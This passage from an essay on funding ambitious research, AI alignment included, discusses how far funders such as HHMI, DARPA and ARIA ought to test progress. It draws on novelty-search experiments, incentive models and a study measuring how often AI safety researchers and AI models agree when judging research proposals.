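The result is also weak evidence about programs with a fixed aim. An HHMI scientist who sets out to study one disease and discovers something important about another has succeeded. In a program to make AI systems honest, a discovery about something else would be welcome but would not achieve the aim.

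HHMI was not especially reluctant to stop people, either. It ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remaining ones at the second. ARPA-E, by comparison, canceled between 5 and 11 percent of its projects. Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's recent achievements clearly affected the second review but not the first. So HHMI did examine its scientists, but the results didn't matter much for about ten years. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

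### Goals that mislead

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that measuring progress toward a very ambitious goal can prevent people from reaching it, because the discoveries that make the goal possible often look nothing like it. Engineers built the first electronic computers with vacuum tubes, but nobody developed vacuum tubes in order to build a computer. An agency that judged early vacuum tube research by its progress toward a computer would have stopped the research.

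The idea came partly from their experiments with simulated robots. A program created many robots, kept the best, and varied them to produce the next generation. In one maze, the most direct route toward the exit led into a dead end. The program solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs when it kept the robots that finished closest to the exit, and in 39 of 40 when it ignored the exit and kept the robots that ended up somewhere new.

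The experiment shows that a reasonable measure of progress can be worse than none. But searching for novelty worked in a small, closed maze, where a robot soon runs out of new places to end up other than the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, letting robots wander off indefinitely, this method rarely found the exit either. Research is also unbounded, and a funder who pays for anything new must still decide what counts as new and which new things to pay for next. Those decisions need some kind of judgment about value.

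Stanley and Lehman did not object to measuring progress toward modest goals. Their argument depends on how many unknown steps lie between the present and the aim. Have Blue had few, because its designers already knew the principle. Speech recognition had more, and Dragon, the system whose approach scaled best, would very probably have failed the 1976 exam. Aligning AI systems more capable than people may involve many unknown steps, so their objection applies to it with some force. The objection applies less well to a program with a fixed deadline. If dangerous systems might arrive within a few years, an unguided search may well find the right stepping stones too late.

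### Changing the exam

The simplest reply to these objections is that a funder can revise an exam when it stops being useful. ARIA now sets new targets every eight weeks, and ARPA-E's directors change milestones often. In the invented example with two kinds of work, a funder who noticed that the untested kind was disappearing could start to test it, if anyone knew how. But a funder could also revise an exam to rescue a favorite project. Announcing changes publicly in advance, as ARC did with its contest, makes such a rescue harder to hide.

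A better reply, at least for early research, is to test what a team has learned instead of how well its method performs. The National Academies described a focus on learning as a recognized way to deal with uncertain research. They cited Thomas Edison, who said after more than 9,000 failed experiments on a battery that he now knew "several thousand things that won't work".

Manso's model supports this reply. A researcher who tries the new method needs to know whether it failed so they can go back to the familiar one. With the numbers above, someone who never learned the result and stuck with the new method would expect only 0.8 successes, instead of 1.02. So exploration needs tests, but losing money or a job because of them discourages it. Manso found that a funder who wants people to explore must give them prompt feedback, but is better off giving none if the aim is to have them repeat a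 known method.

Before an experiment, a team could write down which result would change its plans, and it would pass the exam if the experiment gave a clear answer either way. DeepMind's test of autoencoders would have passed, even though the autoencoders lost. Teams could game this by running experiments whose results everyone can guess, so someone still has to judge whether the question was worth asking.

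That judge should probably not be the performer. In Elliott's program at DARPA, one group designed the tests and others built the AI, and ARIA's red teams attack software that they did not write. Separate examiners remove the temptation to choose an easy test. They can also hide part of the test, though the hidden part can cover only what they know how to measure. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept one benchmark from their AI agents.

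Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work. In their model, an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to another, with weaker ones, so that the rewards cannot draw anyone away from the unmeasured work. A research agency could put one team on a benchmark and give another steady funding to study whether the benchmark measures anything useful. This fails if the work can't be divided, for instance because only the people who built a system understand it well enough to see what its score leaves out.

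### Triage without a right answer

Some aims are hard to test because qualified people disagree about what success looks like. DARPA's In the Moment program, which began in 2022, deliberately took on such a problem. It aimed to develop algorithms that people would trust to help decide whom to treat first when there are more casualties than medics can handle. Two experienced medics may choose differently without either being clearly wrong.

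The program therefore measured alignment as agreement with trusted human decision-makers. Its researchers studied what influences these people's choices, including how much risk they accept, how closely they follow protocol, and whether they consider who was to blame for an injury. They then tried to build algorithms that would make the same choices as a person with a given profile. The program also studied whether people would be willing to hand decisions over to these algorithms.

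This was a sensible way to score a problem that has no answer key. Accuracy tests don't measure whether an algorithm shares a particular medic's priorities, which a commander may reasonably want. It also showed the disagreement among experts that a single "correct" answer for each case would have hidden.

But agreement doesn't measure whether the trusted people are right. Suppose experts choose the option that saves the most lives in 80 percent of a set of difficult cases. An algorithm that copies them perfectly scores 100 percent on agreement, while one that always saves the most lives scores 80. Agreement is also little help in evaluating a system that makes decisions no expert could check, which is the hardest part of alignment. And a system might agree with people in every exercise for reasons that would lead it to act differently in a real emergency.

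### How far experts agree

Most ways of improving an exam leave more to expert judgment, so the quality of that judgment matters. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often AI safety researchers agree about which proposals are better. They had an AI model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

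The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers who had not been part of the same discussion. Guessing would match 50 percent of the time.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
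| Final set of 92 pairs | 77% |

Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which rose clearly only among researchers who still felt strongly confident afterward. For the final set, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals' scores. They estimated the 77 percent partly by combining scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent. So experts can agree about clear cases, but Baig and colleagues had to discard most of the comparisons to find them.

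The recorded discussions help explain the low starting point. In 17 percent of disagreements, someone had misread the proposal. More time would fix this, as the schedule allowed about six minutes to read and score each proposal. But 23 percent came from different beliefs about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 percent from different views of what makes research valuable. More careful reading would not resolve either kind. The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, because one model wrote them all.

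AI models did worse. The best one Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 percent of the time. It did so on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which means it did so on only about a quarter of the other 18. It seems to have given too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although it was told not to. *rTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness when AI agents designed cheap follow-up experiments to new papers. The agents were better at proposing experiments than at judging them, and there was no evidence that the experiment an agent picked was better than the first one it had written.

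Like In the Moment, TASTE measures agreement rather than truth. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, and if the field's experts share a mistaken belief, a model could get a perfect score by sharing it too. The results still weaken the case for replacing exams with expert opinion. OpenAI's 2023 plan depended on persuading the machine learning and safety community that it had solved alignment, but the researchers who judged proposals for TASTE, working alone, agreed hardly more often than chance.

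### Asking for an exemption

Christian Macedonia, the former DARPA manager, would exempt some programs from the catechism. He told The Learning Agency that he would add a question about whether a program suits Heilmeier's framework: "should it be considered exempt? If exempt, please explain." He worried about what the world would have lost if nobody had ever had the chance "to think outside the old order".

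The best argument for his idea is that a bad exam can be worse than none. A proposer who must name a test will name one, even a bad one, and a team that depends on passing it will work on whatever it measures. Admitting that no good test exists yet would at least warn the funder. That admission would also have suited the ARPANET in 1966, when nobody could have named a military user.

However, someone has to decide which explanations to accept. Suppose that 20 programs ask for an exemption and 5 of them deserve it. If a panel judges each request correctly 77 percent of the time, it will grant about seven, and nearly half of those will be mistakes. If it is right 60 percent of the time, it will grant nine, and six will be mistakes. (These figures borrow the agreement rates from TASTE as if they were accuracy, which is probably generous.)

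A narrower exemption would be safer. Macedonia's wording exempts programs from the whole framework, but a program that can't name an exam can still state its aim plainly, give a total cost and accept an end date. The agency could limit such programs to a small share of its budget and follow HHMI in giving them a long first term, then having outsiders seriously review what they found. A group like MIRI could have qualified for this funding, but it would have had to show the reviewers its private research.
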